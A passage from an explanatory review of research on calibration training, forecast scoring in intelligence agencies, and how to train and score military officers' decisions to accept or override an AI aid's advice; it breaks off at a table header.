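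Comparison classes might reduce noise by giving people a stable starting point, so that their forecasts depend less on what they happen to have read recently. If so, training for reliance on an AI aid could improve discrimination by teaching officers which cues to ignore, such as fluent writing. This is an extrapolation, because the model estimates only how much noise changed, and Satopää and colleagues did not try to identify its causes.

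### Instruction, feedback or effort

Everyone in the tournament received Brier scores, and leaderboards showed how they ranked. The comparison between trained and untrained forecasters therefore tests the module only among people who were getting feedback. It can't show what the scores themselves contributed, or whether the module would have worked without them. The benefits of training lasted all year. Moore and colleagues suspect that regular feedback helped to preserve them, but they had no unscored group for comparison.

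According to Moore and colleagues, the module combined instruction with a quiz in which people stated their confidence in their answers and then received feedback on their accuracy. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's subjects had made almost all their progress after one round of feedback, so this short quiz may have produced some of the drop in overconfidence. Scenario training, which improved accuracy in the first year, had no effect on overconfidence.

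The best evidence on feedback alone comes from people who returned for another year. Untrained forecasters who had already received scores for a year averaged 0.39 in the second year, the same as untrained newcomers. In the third year, untrained returning forecasters did worse than the newcomers (0.36 against 0.33), but that year's recruits included people from the rival research groups, who already had experience. Moore and colleagues also found no significant difference in calibration between people with one, two and three years in the tournament. Returning forecasters were not a random sample, but these results show little sign that receiving a Brier score and a rank taught people to forecast. This fits Martin and Mandel's finding that automatic scores did not improve calibration.

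Practice may have made the training more effective, but the project found no significant interaction between training and either experience in the tournament or the number of forecasts people made per question. In the second year, trained veterans scored 13 percent better than untrained veterans, and trained newcomers scored 10 percent better than untrained newcomers. In the third year, the advantages were 9 percent for veterans and 3 percent for newcomers.

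Trained forecasters also revised their forecasts more often. Among people working alone, those with training made 1.58 forecasts per question in the first year, compared with 1.35 for those without. In the third year the figures were 4.27 and 1.90. Members of the project wrote in Scientific American that trained people made smaller, more frequent updates. People who check the news more often usually score better, so some of the apparent improvement in judgment could be due to diligence.

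Making more forecasts seems to explain only a modest part of the benefit of training. In the first year, trained individuals scored about 0.12 better than untrained ones on a standardized scale, and in the project's analysis, extra forecasts per question accounted for about 0.02 of this. The same indirect effect appeared in the third year but not clearly in the second or fourth. Mellers and colleagues also found that training still predicted better scores after they adjusted for the date of a person's first forecast and the number of forecasts they made. These adjustments are less trustworthy than the original random assignment because people chose how often to update.

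### Counting the days without a forecast

The tournament's Brier score ignored the days before a person's first forecast, so people could improve their scores by waiting for more news. In *Individual foresight*, Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025) proposed a time-weighted Brier score that covers every day a question is open. A day without a forecast counts as if the person had given each possible answer the same probability, and errors count for more as the closing date approaches. In the version they recommend, the weight rises in proportion to the day number, so day 10 counts ten times as much as day 1.

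Suppose a yes-no question stays open for ten days and the event happens. Four forecasters would receive these scores:

| Forecasts | Tournament score | Time-weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| 70% throughout | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Nothing until day 8, then 90% | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| 70% for five days, then 30% | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| 30% for five days, then 70% | 0.58 | 0.40 |

The new score penalizes the person who waits until day 8, but the forecaster who starts well and ends badly gets the worst result of the four, so it doesn't simply reward being right early. Schuler and colleagues reason that forecasting gets easier as evidence accumulates, so a late error shows less foresight than an early one. They acknowledge that early forecasts may be more useful because people have to base decisions on them, but reply that someone who is right early and wrong later was probably lucky.

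Schuler and colleagues scored 414,168 results from 9,694 forecasters on 498 tournament questions in several ways. Training and teams were associated with slightly better ordinary Brier scores, but had no detectable association with time-weighted Brier scores. Only membership of the elite teams predicted much better results. Schuler and colleagues suggest that training and team discussion may take up time and so delay forecasts.

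The extra weight on late errors probably did not remove the effect, because training also showed no association with two other scores that weight every day equally but fill in the days before a person's first forecast. The results therefore depend mainly on how the scoring treats people who have not yet made a forecast. They are also compatible with a small benefit, because Schuler and colleagues tested 29 variables and set a very strict standard for each.

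The re-analysis doesn't overturn the finding that trained people made better forecasts when they did forecast. Mellers and colleagues compared forecasts made in the same period of a question's life, and in the first year the trained groups did better in all three periods. Whether the delay matters depends on the job. A staff officer who spends an extra hour checking an AI aid's advice may judge it more accurately but still be too late for the commander's decision. Scores based only on completed decisions would not reflect the harm from that delay, so trainers would need to set a deadline or give a score for not answering.

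### Conditions that staff work usually lacks

IARPA tried to write questions that could be settled unambiguously, generally within a year, and it avoided events that seemed less than 10 percent or more than 90 percent likely. Staff work rarely produces such questions. For example, if a commander rejects a route recommended by an AI aid, nobody will find out whether the convoy would have arrived sooner by that route.

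The tournament also had enough questions to separate skill from luck. Forecasters in Moore and colleagues' data answered 65 questions on average. The best forecasters were unlucky on the question about the South and East China Seas. They had been lowering their probabilities for months when, in December 2011, a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer. The trained teams averaged a score of 1.44 on that question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone.

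Detecting the effect of training took many people as well as many questions. The first-year comparison of individuals involved 119 forecasters with probability training and 152 without. In an exercise with 30 officers, half of them trained, a benefit of the same size would be only about 1.3 times its standard error if the officers' scores varied as much as the forecasters' did. The exercise would probably miss it, even if each officer made as many scored judgments as the forecasters did.

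Finally, the forecasters were volunteers. Nearly two-thirds had some postgraduate education, and all had completed about two hours of tests and training exercises before they began. Most then spent several hours a week on their forecasts and were paid $150 to $250 a year, regardless of accuracy. They could skip questions that didn't interest them or they felt unable to judge. Officers in an exercise, by contrast, have usually been ordered to attend and have to deal with whatever advice the AI aid gives them.

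## Calibration training for intelligence analysts and military officers

Between 2015 and 2023, Friedman surveyed 1,894 students at the National War College in the United States, the Canadian Forces College, NATO's defense college and Norway's school for defense intelligence. This group was much closer to military staff than the tournament's volunteers were. Officers in Canada, Europe and the United States normally have to attend a college of this kind when they become colonels. Of the respondents, 73 percent were serving in the military, and the rest were civilians from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and similar bodies. They came from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. In most of the 19 cohorts, over 90 percent of students took part, so the sample was not limited to people who enjoy forecasting.

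Each respondent judged the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true, for a total of 63,130 assessments. Most of the statements concerned current military, economic and political facts. All 19 cohorts were overconfident. When the officials said 90 percent, they were right only about 58 percent of the time, and when they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. They were about as overconfident as online workers who took one of the same surveys. Using words instead of numbers did not help, since 32 percent of the statements that officials called "almost certain" were false.

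The average Brier score was 0.280, and 68 percent of the officials scored worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50 percent every time. The statements they rated as more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence roughly cancelled out the value of this knowledge. Friedman calculated that 96 percent of them would have scored better if they had been less certain about every statement.

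The officials also leaned towards believing whatever statement they were shown. Friedman asked some of them to estimate the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others to estimate the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two averages should add up to about 100 percent. Across 280 such questions, they added up to 110 percent. Friedman suggests that people find it easier to imagine how a claim could be true than how it could be false, and that they tend to agree with what is put to them. An officer reading an AI aid's recommendation similarly has a single claim to confirm or reject, though these surveys did not test responses to AI advice.

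### A two-minute briefing

Friedman also tested a remedy for overconfidence. Before the survey, 689 randomly chosen officials read a briefing that took two minutes on average, and 643 others did not. The briefing explained that earlier cohorts had been overconfident, showed their calibration curve, and said that almost all of those officials would have scored better if they had expressed less certainty.

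The officials who read it had an average Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others. The difference is about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is large for two minutes of reading. Even so, the officials who read it did worse than someone who always answered 50 percent. Their answers were an average of 23 percentage points away from 50 percent, compared with 28 for the others. Friedman estimates that this extra caution accounts for 91 percent of the improvement. The uncertainty range is 65 to 148 percent, so caution may explain anywhere from about two-thirds of the improvement to all of it.

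The briefing included no practice or personal scores. The officials learned about other people's errors, and the lesson applied to them because they shared the same bias. When 96 percent of a group is too certain, a general warning applies to nearly everyone.

Friedman could not use ordinary calibration training because each cohort was available for only one survey. Nobody tested the officials again, so we don't know whether they were still more cautious a week later. Friedman raises the possibility that some short interventions only prime people for the immediate task, and suggests building those into routine procedures. Students at a college may also be more receptive to such a lesson than officers doing their regular jobs.

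### A course with repeated tests

Kelly and Mandel studied a much longer program, Calibrated Probability Assessments, an online course sold by Hubbard Decision Research that usually takes three to four hours. They recruited 70 intelligence analysts from across the Canadian government to take it. The analysts had an average of five years' experience, and most were civilians. One of their organizations already used the course and had asked for an evaluation.

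The course includes six tests, with a total of 100 true-or-false questions and 100 questions that ask for a range. After each test, the analysts saw the right answers and a comparison of their expected and actual results. They also learned two techniques:

- The equivalent bet: imagine winning $1,000 if your answer is right, or instead spinning a wheel that pays $1,000 with a probability equal to your stated confidence. If you would rather spin the wheel, your confidence is too high. If you would rather bet on your answer, it is too low.
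- The premortem: assume that your answer is wrong, think of reasons why, and adjust it.

About a week before the course and again a day or two after it, the analysts answered 40 questions about the populations of large cities. Half were true-or-false questions, such as whether New York had more people than Tokyo in 2020, and the analysts gave their confidence in each answer. For the other half, the analysts gave a range they were 90 percent sure contained a city's population. A well-calibrated analyst's ranges would contain the true figure about 18 times out of 20.

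The course made the analysts much less overconfident on the ranges, where they had been very overconfident, but more underconfident on the true-or-false questions, where they had been underconfident from the start. Their accuracy on the true-or-false questions was 80 percent before the course and 76 percent after it, a difference that could be chance, but their confidence fell by more than that. Average bias across both kinds of question fell from 21 points of overconfidence to 1 point, but this average combines opposite errors.

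The course also left some of the overconfidence on ranges. Underconfidence on the true-or-false questions averaged 12 points over the two rounds and was greater in the second. For the overall figure to be 1 point, participants must still have been overconfident on the ranges by more than 10 points.

Kelly and Mandel had expected overconfidence on both kinds of question, and they call it fortuitous that the biases ran in opposite directions. The course would have seemed highly effective if they had tested only ranges, and harmful if they had tested only true-or-false questions. Friedman cites this study as evidence that training improves judgment, but judgment improved only on the ranges.

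The course's content may explain the result. The course repeatedly taught that most people are overconfident, advised analysts to start with extremely wide ranges, and had them look for reasons they were wrong but not reasons they were right. This approach suits most audiences, but Canadian analysts may be an exception because their real forecasts have also tended to be underconfident. There was no control group, so we can't be sure that the course caused the changes. However, familiarity with the test alone seems unlikely to have increased bias on one half of it and reduced bias on the other.

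### Bias shift and better monitoring

Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course produced a bias shift, in which people lower their confidence in all their answers, rather than better monitoring, which is the ability to track how likely one's own answers are to be right. Better monitoring would have led people to lower their confidence where it was too high and raise it where it was too low.

Suppose two groups each answer a set of questions, and each group is more confident about half of its answers than about the rest. After training, everyone cuts their confidence by 10 points. The last two rows show what would happen if training instead taught people to sort their answers better and to state the right confidence in each half.

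| Group | Confidence in each half | Right in each half | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident, before | 90%, 70% | 80%, 60% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Overconfident, after the cut | 80%, 60% | 80%, 60% | 0 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Underconfident, before | 80%, 60% | 90%, 70% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Underconfident, after the cut | 70%, 50% | 90%, 70% | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
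| Overconfident, better monitoring | 90%, 50% | 90%, 50% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Underconfident, better monitoring | 100%, 60% | 100%, 60% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

The cut makes the first group perfectly calibrated and quadruples the second group's calibration error. It leaves discrimination unchanged because each answer stays in the same half. Better monitoring helps both groups, even though neither knows more about the questions than before, and it helps the first group four times as much as the cut does.

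Kelly and Mandel offer a second argument for a bias shift, but it is much weaker evidence than the opposite effects on the two kinds of question. Analysts who improved most on the ranges were not the ones who improved most on the true-or-false questions (the correlation was −0.06). If the course had strengthened a general ability to monitor oneself, the two changes should have gone together. But a general bias shift might also have made them go together, since an analyst who took the warnings to heart might become more cautious on both. And with only 20 questions of each kind per round, each person's change was measured roughly, which alone would weaken any correlation.

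Even that evidence concerns only average confidence. Kelly and Mandel did not report whether the analysts became better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. They could not have measured this for the ranges, because every range had the same 90 percent confidence level.

Haddara and Rahnev (2022), in *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition*, measured the effect of feedback on a simple visual task. People saw a grid of Xs and Os for half a second, decided which letter was more common and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. About half of them then learned whether they had been right. One experiment had 443 participants and lasted a day. The other had 75, who each completed 3,500 trials over a week. Feedback made people's average confidence correspond more closely to their skill, but it did not help them tell their right answers from their wrong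 ones, even after seven days. Baranski and Petrusic had reported roughly the opposite, that feedback after each trial improved discrimination but not calibration. Haddara and Rahnev had far more participants than earlier experiments on feedback in such tasks, but they also used a different measure of calibration, which compared people with one another.

The most hopeful evidence that practice can improve monitoring has also become weaker. In an experiment discussed earlier, eight sessions of scored confidence ratings seemed to strengthen the link between confidence and accuracy. Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2022), in *Metacognitive Improvement*, re-analyzed the data and found that the gain had appeared suddenly at the start of training, along with a jump in confidence, with no detectable gain from the remaining sessions. At the same moment, participants had begun to earn money for good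 ratings, and the lowest rating had changed from meaning a guess to meaning they were sure they had made a mistake. Rouy and colleagues repeated the training with both problems corrected and found moderate evidence that it did not improve monitoring. However, they had only 18 participants and used the original experiment's control group instead of recruiting their own.

Officers may have more to learn from feedback than people who count letters, because an AI aid's errors can follow patterns that an officer could learn to recognize. But nothing here suggests that officers would learn those patterns from scores alone.

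### Training that teaches only suspicion

A bias shift in reliance would mean accepting more or less of an AI aid's advice without getting better at choosing which advice to accept. Suppose an aid gives 100 pieces of advice, of which 80 are right. An officer who cannot tell good advice from bad accepts 90 percent of each, and so acts on 18 errors and overrides 8 correct answers. After a course full of stories about AI failures, the officer accepts only 60 percent of each, and so acts on 12 errors but overrides 32 correct answers. Over-reliance has fallen by a third, but under-reliance has quadrupled, and total mistakes have risen from 26 to 44.

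If acting on an error is four times as bad as rejecting a correct answer, the officer's loss is 80 units both before and after the course. The course would increase the loss with a more accurate aid and reduce it with a less accurate one. Reporting only the officer's rate of over-reliance would make the course look like a success in all three cases.

Friedman's practical advice has the same weakness when applied to AI. Friedman tells officials to treat a likely event as closer to 60 percent than to 90, and to correct other people's advice in the same way. This works well for the surveyed officials. Their 90 percent claims were true 58 percent of the time, and would have earned a Brier score of about 0.35 as stated but 0.24 if changed to 60 percent. But if an AI aid's 90 percent claims are right 90 percent of the time, the same change would worsen the score from 0.09 to 0.18, so how far to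 discount an adviser depends on that adviser's record.

Research on language models already shows signs of this problem. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compares three changes to how a model presents its advice on difficult questions. Highlighting the words the model was unsure about and removing its direct answers each only reduced over-reliance, and both took people more time. A permanent disclaimer did best, improving appropriate reliance on one of the two tasks. The shift can also be towards more trust. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw a model's reasoning accepted more of its answers, whether correct or not.

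Intelligence analysts face a closely related problem when they check images for signs of AI. Several earlier training programs taught people to catch more fakes but also made them reject more genuine photographs. In one, accuracy on AI-generated faces rose by nearly 20 percentage points, while accuracy on real faces fell by 5. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with 32 US government analysts. Each analyst judged 40 images, attended a 30-minute session with an expert, and judged 40 more. Overall accuracy rose by 9 points from 72 percent. Accuracy on real images rose by 14 points, which implies a gain of roughly 4 points on the AI-generated ones.

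A shift in bias can't improve accuracy on both types of image at once, so these analysts seem to have become better at telling them apart. However, the true gain on real images could be anywhere from about 1 to 28 points. Kamali and colleagues gave half the analysts the two sets of images in reverse order, so easier images can't explain the improvement, but it could still come from practice on the first 40.

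The session may have avoided making the analysts suspicious of every image because the expert also asked what AI tends to be unable to produce, which gave them a reason to accept an image as well as reasons to reject one. If that is why the session helped, officers would need to learn where an AI aid is dependable as well as where it fails. Kamali and colleagues did not test this part of the session separately.

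### What a study has to measure

To distinguish a bias shift from better discrimination, researchers need to report how often trainees accept correct advice and how often they accept incorrect advice. If both rates fall, trainees have become more suspicious, though they may also have become better or worse at telling good advice from bad. If they accept incorrect advice less often and correct advice just as often, their discrimination has improved. Researchers can't distinguish these cases by measuring only overall agreement with the aid or by asking trainees how much they trust it.

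Trainees should also face some cases where they start out too trusting and others where they start out too skeptical, as Kelly and Mandel's analysts did by accident. Researchers could arrange this with two aids, one better than officers expect and one worse. Officers who had only become more cautious would improve with the poor aid but get worse with the good one.

Sorting people by their initial bias is riskier. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), 249 people solved logic problems with help from an AI that was right two-thirds of the time, and some of them received a tutorial intended to correct their view of their own ability. Among tutorial recipients who had underestimated themselves on the first six problems, accuracy then fell from 73 to 55 percent, while those who had overestimated themselves improved slightly. This could be another correction that harms people who err in the other direction,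 but luck could also explain the drop. With only six problems, many people underestimate their score simply because they had a lucky run, and their luck will usually be worse on the next six. Across all participants, those with the tutorial did no better or worse at the end than those without it. A fair test would sort people on one set of problems, measure the change on two others, and compare them with untrained people sorted the same way.

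Rahnev (2025) found that many measures of monitoring depend strongly on how well people do the underlying task, so a change in difficulty between two tests could look like a change in monitoring. Most measures also gave inconsistent results when the same people took a test again. They are safer for comparing large groups than for judging whether one officer has improved.

Finally, researchers need to retest trainees after a delay. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026), which proposes training people to resist AI errors by exposing them to such errors, calls for a randomized trial that tracks people's actual decisions about AI some time after the course. It notes that similar training against misinformation starts to wear off after about 13 days unless people receive a reminder. Half of Kelly and Mandel's analysts took their final test within a day of finishing the course, and Friedman's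 officials began their survey right after reading the briefing.

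## How intelligence agencies have scored their analysts

Intelligence analysts judge questions whose answers trainers can't yet look up, such as whether a government will survive the year. A few researchers have scored the judgments analysts make in their work. Their methods are relevant to reliance training because much of an AI aid's advice, like analysts' judgments, comes as prose, which trainers would have to turn into claims that can prove right or wrong.

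### Turning a report into forecasts

Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, give an invented passage that resembles those in real US reports. It expresses moderate confidence that a country will be at greater risk of widespread internal violence in the next year, and adds that one armed group might confront another. To make such a passage scoreable, they asked whether a lethal confrontation between the two groups would occur before January 1, 2014. They defined this as at least 100 deaths within a week, with at least ten on each side. This definition changes the claim. If 60 people died, the forecast would count as wrong, though many readers would think the report had been right.

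An analyst's forecast must also include a numerical probability to be scored. Mandel and Tetlock (2018) recount in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* how Sherman Kent, a founder of modern intelligence analysis, asked colleagues what they meant by a "serious possibility" that the Soviet Union would invade Yugoslavia in 1951. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

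One solution is a fixed table that converts words to numbers. US estimates use seven standard expressions of likelihood, and *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) suggests spacing them evenly, so that "likely" counts as about 65 percent. Analysts could also record a number privately without changing the published wording. Stastny and Lehner instead asked experienced analysts to read each report and state the probability it implied. On 22 of the 83 questions that had two or more readers, the answers differed by at least 50 percentage points. A score based on these readings depends on the reader as much as on the analyst. If one reader takes a passage to mean 30 percent and another takes it to mean 80, and the event happens, the report's Brier score is 0.49 by the first reading and 0.04 by the second.

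Finally, someone has to decide whether the event happened. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, had two outside experts do this for reports by 15 Canadian government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa. These analysts had already put numbers on most of their forecasts in internal versions of the reports. Even so, well over half of their judgments dropped out before scoring:

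| Stage | Judgments left |
|---|---|
| All judgments, March 2005 to December 2011 | 3,881 |
| Forecasts, without explanations or "if X, then Y" claims | 2,315 |
| Forecasts with a numerical probability | 1,943 |
| Forecasts with a clear outcome | 1,562 |
| Forecasts by individual analysts, with complete records | 1,514 |

The two experts agreed on 90 percent of the 50 forecasts they both judged. Even a low error rate in the recorded outcomes matters when forecasts are good. If 5 percent were wrong, a forecaster who was always certain and always right would score 0.05 instead of 0.

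### Accurate but cautious analysts in Canada

The 1,514 Canadian forecasts had a Brier score of 0.074, with a calibration error of 0.016, discrimination of 0.182 and uncertainty of 0.240. In 94 percent of cases, the analysts put the probability on the correct side of 50 percent. The exclusions don't explain this result. When Mandel and Barnes added the forecasts with ambiguous outcomes, the score was 0.090, and when they counted vaguely worded forecasts as 50 percent, it was 0.097.

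Some of the forecasts may have been easy, even though the uncertainty figure implies that the events happened in about 40 or 60 percent of cases. An analyst can phrase the same safe prediction as something that will happen (the president will stay in office) or something that won't (the president will fall), so a nearly even mix of outcomes does not prove that the questions were hard.

Unlike the officials in Friedman's surveys, these analysts were underconfident, by 7.6 points on average. Their underconfidence was greater on questions that mattered more to policymakers, and greater on hard questions than on easy ones, which reverses the usual pattern. Mandel and Barnes suspect that a professional norm of caution is the reason. The analysts had to defend each forecast to their managers and to skeptical officials, and they knew the consequences of a serious mistake.

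The analysts seem to have achieved this accuracy without systematic feedback on their forecasts, so scoring is not the only way to become well calibrated. Expertise and review by colleagues may have been responsible instead, and senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones. But managers and peers helped shape each forecast, so the scores reflect the organization's accuracy more than any individual's.

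Mandel and Barnes also showed that an agency can correct a consistent bias without training anyone. They replaced each stated probability f with

f^2.2 / (f^2.2 + (1 − f)^2.2)

The formula turns 75 percent into 92 percent and 90 percent into 99 percent. It cut the calibration error from 0.016 to 0.002, which would lower the Brier score to about 0.060. The exponent was fitted to these same forecasts, so the gain on new ones would probably be smaller, and the paper advises other agencies to study their own records before copying the formula. A military staff could use the same method to correct officers' estimates of the probability that an AI aid is right, but only if it records those estimates as numbers and not just the officers' decisions to accept or override the aid.

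### American reports against a prediction market

Stastny and Lehner compared the US reports with an internal prediction market. Intelligence staff on a classified network used points to buy and sell shares in answers to forecasting questions, and the price of a share served as the group's probability for that answer. Several hundred people took part regularly. The comparison covered 99 questions drawn from 41 reports published between October 2012 and May 2014.

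On average, the market's probabilities were 0.302 away from the outcome, while those that readers inferred from the reports were 0.416 away. Access to later news probably wasn't the main reason for the market's advantage. The market's questions opened weeks or months after the reports came out, but its advantage was smallest on the questions with the longest delays.

Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, used the same data to challenge the conclusion. The five readers had also stated their own views before and after reading each report:

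| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own view, before reading | 0.194 |
| Readers' interpretation of the report | 0.252 |
| Readers' own view, after reading | 0.150 |

Individual readers did about as well as the market, so the result is weak evidence for the wisdom of crowds. Mandel also argues that readers' own opinions influenced their interpretations of the reports, citing a correlation of 0.52 between the two. This is less convincing, because an informed reader and a sound report should often agree about the same event even if neither influences the other. Still, nobody can tell from these data whether the reports were inaccurate or merely hard to read as probabilities.

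The probabilities from both the market and the reports were too high overall. By Stastny and Lehner's counts, only about 18 of the 99 events occurred, so answering 0 percent every time would have earned a Brier score of about 0.18, roughly as good as the market's. Of the 15 events with market probabilities of 60 to 80 percent, four happened. Strict definitions such as the 100-death threshold may have contributed, but the reports did no better on 28 questions that kept the original loose wording.

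### Nuclear estimates that improved

The clearest sign of improvement over time comes from National Intelligence Estimates, the most authoritative reports of the US agencies. Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, examined what they said between 1957 and 1966 about which countries intended to build nuclear weapons. Of 253 judgments, 54 were too vague to test. Close to 80 percent of the other 199 were correct, but the early ones were much worse than the later ones. Miller's online appendix shows how often judgments proved true when their wording implied a high probability:

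| Implied probability | 1957–58 | 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 6 of 17 | 25 of 33 |
| 95% | 4 of 5 | 9 of 11 |
| 100% | 6 of 14 | 29 of 31 |

Miller attributes the improvement to learning from early failures and tests several other explanations. The first American spy satellites arrived in 1959, but they mostly watched countries other than those on which the estimates improved. The share of untestable judgments fell slightly, so analysts did not protect their record by becoming vaguer. But the sample is smaller than it looks, because the judgments come from only seven estimates that repeatedly covered the same countries, including 20 judgments each on West Germany and Japan.

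*How Good Is Your Batting Average?* (Marchio, 2016) reports that the agencies reviewed more than 200 estimates between 1955 and 1962 in a series of "validity studies." These sorted judgments into those that had held up, those that had not and those that nobody could yet assess. They gave no percentages, and anything the agencies may have learned did not come from Brier scores. Most of the effort went into explaining why estimates had gone wrong, which is closer to feedback about the task than to feedback about calibration.

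A lesson from one subject could also have misled analysts working on another. The 1958 review of estimates on the Soviet Union blamed the worst political errors on a reluctance to expect change. But in the nuclear estimates of 1957 and 1958, 18 of the 22 wrong judgments predicted that a country would pursue nuclear weapons when it did not. Analysts who responded to the Soviet review by expecting more change everywhere would have made the nuclear estimates worse.

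### Why routine scoring stayed rare

The validity studies petered out around 1962, and Kent later wrote that the office responsible was "much relieved." In 1969 Kent's former deputy Abbot Smith explained in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* why questions about the estimates' accuracy got such unsatisfactory answers. As Marchio summarizes the argument, scoring the estimates would have meant checking about 25,000 judgments, many of them conditional, hedged or too easy to be worth counting.

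A trial in the 1970s seemed to prove Smith right. Officials scored political forecasts for a year and found that half of the events never had a clear outcome. Many of the rest either happened, but not quite as the estimates had described, or had been almost certain to happen.

Friedman and Zeckhauser answer most of these objections. They accept that some judgments will never be testable, but point out that hospitals record survival rates even though they can't measure every aspect of care. Analysts could add dates and definitions to their forecasts, which would also make them more useful to readers. Someone could rate the importance of each forecast in advance, so that trivial successes counted for less. A small staff could handle the workload, since 25,000 judgments over nearly 20 years is about five per working day.

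They also reply to critics who say that every intelligence question is unique. A score is meant to assess the analyst, not the event, and scorers can judge an analyst's many different forecasts together.

One of Smith's problems, that a prediction may fail because the government read it and acted, has no such solution. The 1961 review of estimates on India noted that some forecasts might have been good when made, but that US policy then changed, perhaps because of the estimate itself. Scorers can leave such cases out, but are then likely to exclude some of the most valuable warnings.

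Secrecy also makes it hard to recruit readers, because few people are allowed to read the most sensitive reports and those people are busy. Stastny and Lehner could recruit only five readers, and 16 of their 99 questions had only one reader.

Agencies also have political reasons to avoid keeping score. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, describe "accountability ping-pong," in which critics blame analysts for missing a threat and later for raising a false alarm. Each round of blame pushes analysts towards the opposite error, much like a training course that shifts everyone's bias. Critics could also use a published score against an agency. But without one, people can judge an agency or an analyst by a single famous failure, even if the other forecasts were good. Michael Morell, a former acting director of the CIA, has said that the agency tracks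 its judgments and that the results look like baseball fielding percentages, which are usually well above 90 percent. The public has no figures to check his claim against.

The agencies invested in structured analytic techniques, set procedures meant to reduce bias, instead of measuring accuracy. Congress required their use in 2004. In the best known, the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, analysts compare each piece of evidence with several possible explanations and mark where they conflict. Its inventor, Richards Heuer, doubted that an experiment was needed to show its value and preferred to trust common sense. Mandel and Tetlock cite an experiment in which analysts trained in the method gave less coherent probabilities than untrained colleagues. The trained analysts were more likely to give the parts of a possibility probabilities that added up to more than the probability they gave the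 whole. An agency that doesn't score accuracy has little chance of noticing such a problem.

### Do numbers give false precision?

Many analysts resist stating probabilities as numbers because a figure like "63 percent" seems more precise than anyone's knowledge can justify. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues tested whether this precision matters, using 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament. Rounding the probabilities into the broad categories that verbal expressions imply made the forecasts consistently less accurate, which shows that the finer distinctions contained real information.

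Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, ran survey experiments with national security professionals. Those who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information. These results contradict another worry about numbers, that they will make decision makers reckless.

The same experiments also gave the skeptics some support. When the professionals had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially the least accurate among them. The researchers suggest that training may correct this, and the two-minute briefing in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* later made officials more cautious. An exercise that asks officers how likely an AI aid is to be right could therefore worsen their overconfidence before they receive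 any feedback.

### Accountability for process or for accuracy

US agencies evaluate their analysts mainly on how they work. Official standards call for objectivity, timeliness, use of all available sources and sound reasoning. This lets a supervisor grade a report on the day it appears. Analysts also control their methods but can't control what foreign governments do, so grading by results can punish analysts who reasoned well but were unlucky.

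However, Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that analysts could follow every rule and still be wrong. To find out whether the rules work, an agency has to measure accuracy separately. Marchio reports that by 2016 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US agencies, had begun to do this systematically for the main judgments in the reports it selected for its annual review.

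Experiments have found both harm and benefit in holding people accountable for results. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) note that earlier behavioral research had warned against it because it tended to worsen people's judgment. They randomly assigned more than 1,000 forecasters in a ten-month tournament to be accountable for their process, their results, both or neither. Over this longer period, accountability for results had benefits, and people accountable only for their process forecast less accurately than those accountable for results. Because tournament questions have clear outcomes and the participants' careers did not depend on their results, the findings are a better guide to training analysts than to promoting them.

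A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if people want the best average score, and promotion changes that incentive. Suppose an agency promotes analysts who score below 0.05 on a major forecast. An analyst who believes an event is 70 percent likely and says so can score no better than 0.09, which is too high to qualify. Claiming 90 percent worsens the expected score from 0.21 to 0.25 but raises the chance of promotion from zero to 70 percent.

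Punishing bad scores has the opposite effect. If the agency reprimands anyone who scores above 0.5, an analyst who believes 90 percent can avoid any risk of a reprimand by saying 70. The expected score worsens from 0.09 to 0.13, but the worst possible score is 0.49. The Canadian analysts faced no such formal rule, but their extra caution on important questions is consistent with fear of a conspicuous mistake. Averaging scores over many forecasts weakens both incentives, but analysts could still improve their records by choosing easy questions or vague words.

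Officers would face similar temptations if their reliance scores affected their careers. If superiors notice only the bad advice that an officer followed, the officer can stay safe by overriding anything doubtful. In a command that wants to show it uses AI, accepting the advice may be safer. In either case, the officer can stay safe without learning when the AI is right. Trainers could reduce this problem by showing each officer's score only to that officer and an instructor, and giving commanders the unit's average. Officers might then take the exercise less seriously, but they would have less reason to hide mistakes they could learn from.

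## How to score a decision to accept or override AI advice

Analysts who state probabilities give scorers a number to work with, but an officer with an AI aid usually just accepts its advice or overrides it. Each decision then has one of four outcomes:

| | Officer accepts | Officer overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct acceptance | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct override |

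Suppose an aid answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Trainee A accepts every answer. Trainee B overrides 25 answers, 15 of which are wrong. Trainee C also overrides 25 but picks them at random, so only 5 are wrong.

| Trainee | Right advice accepted | Right advice overridden | Wrong advice accepted | Wrong advice overridden | Correct decisions |
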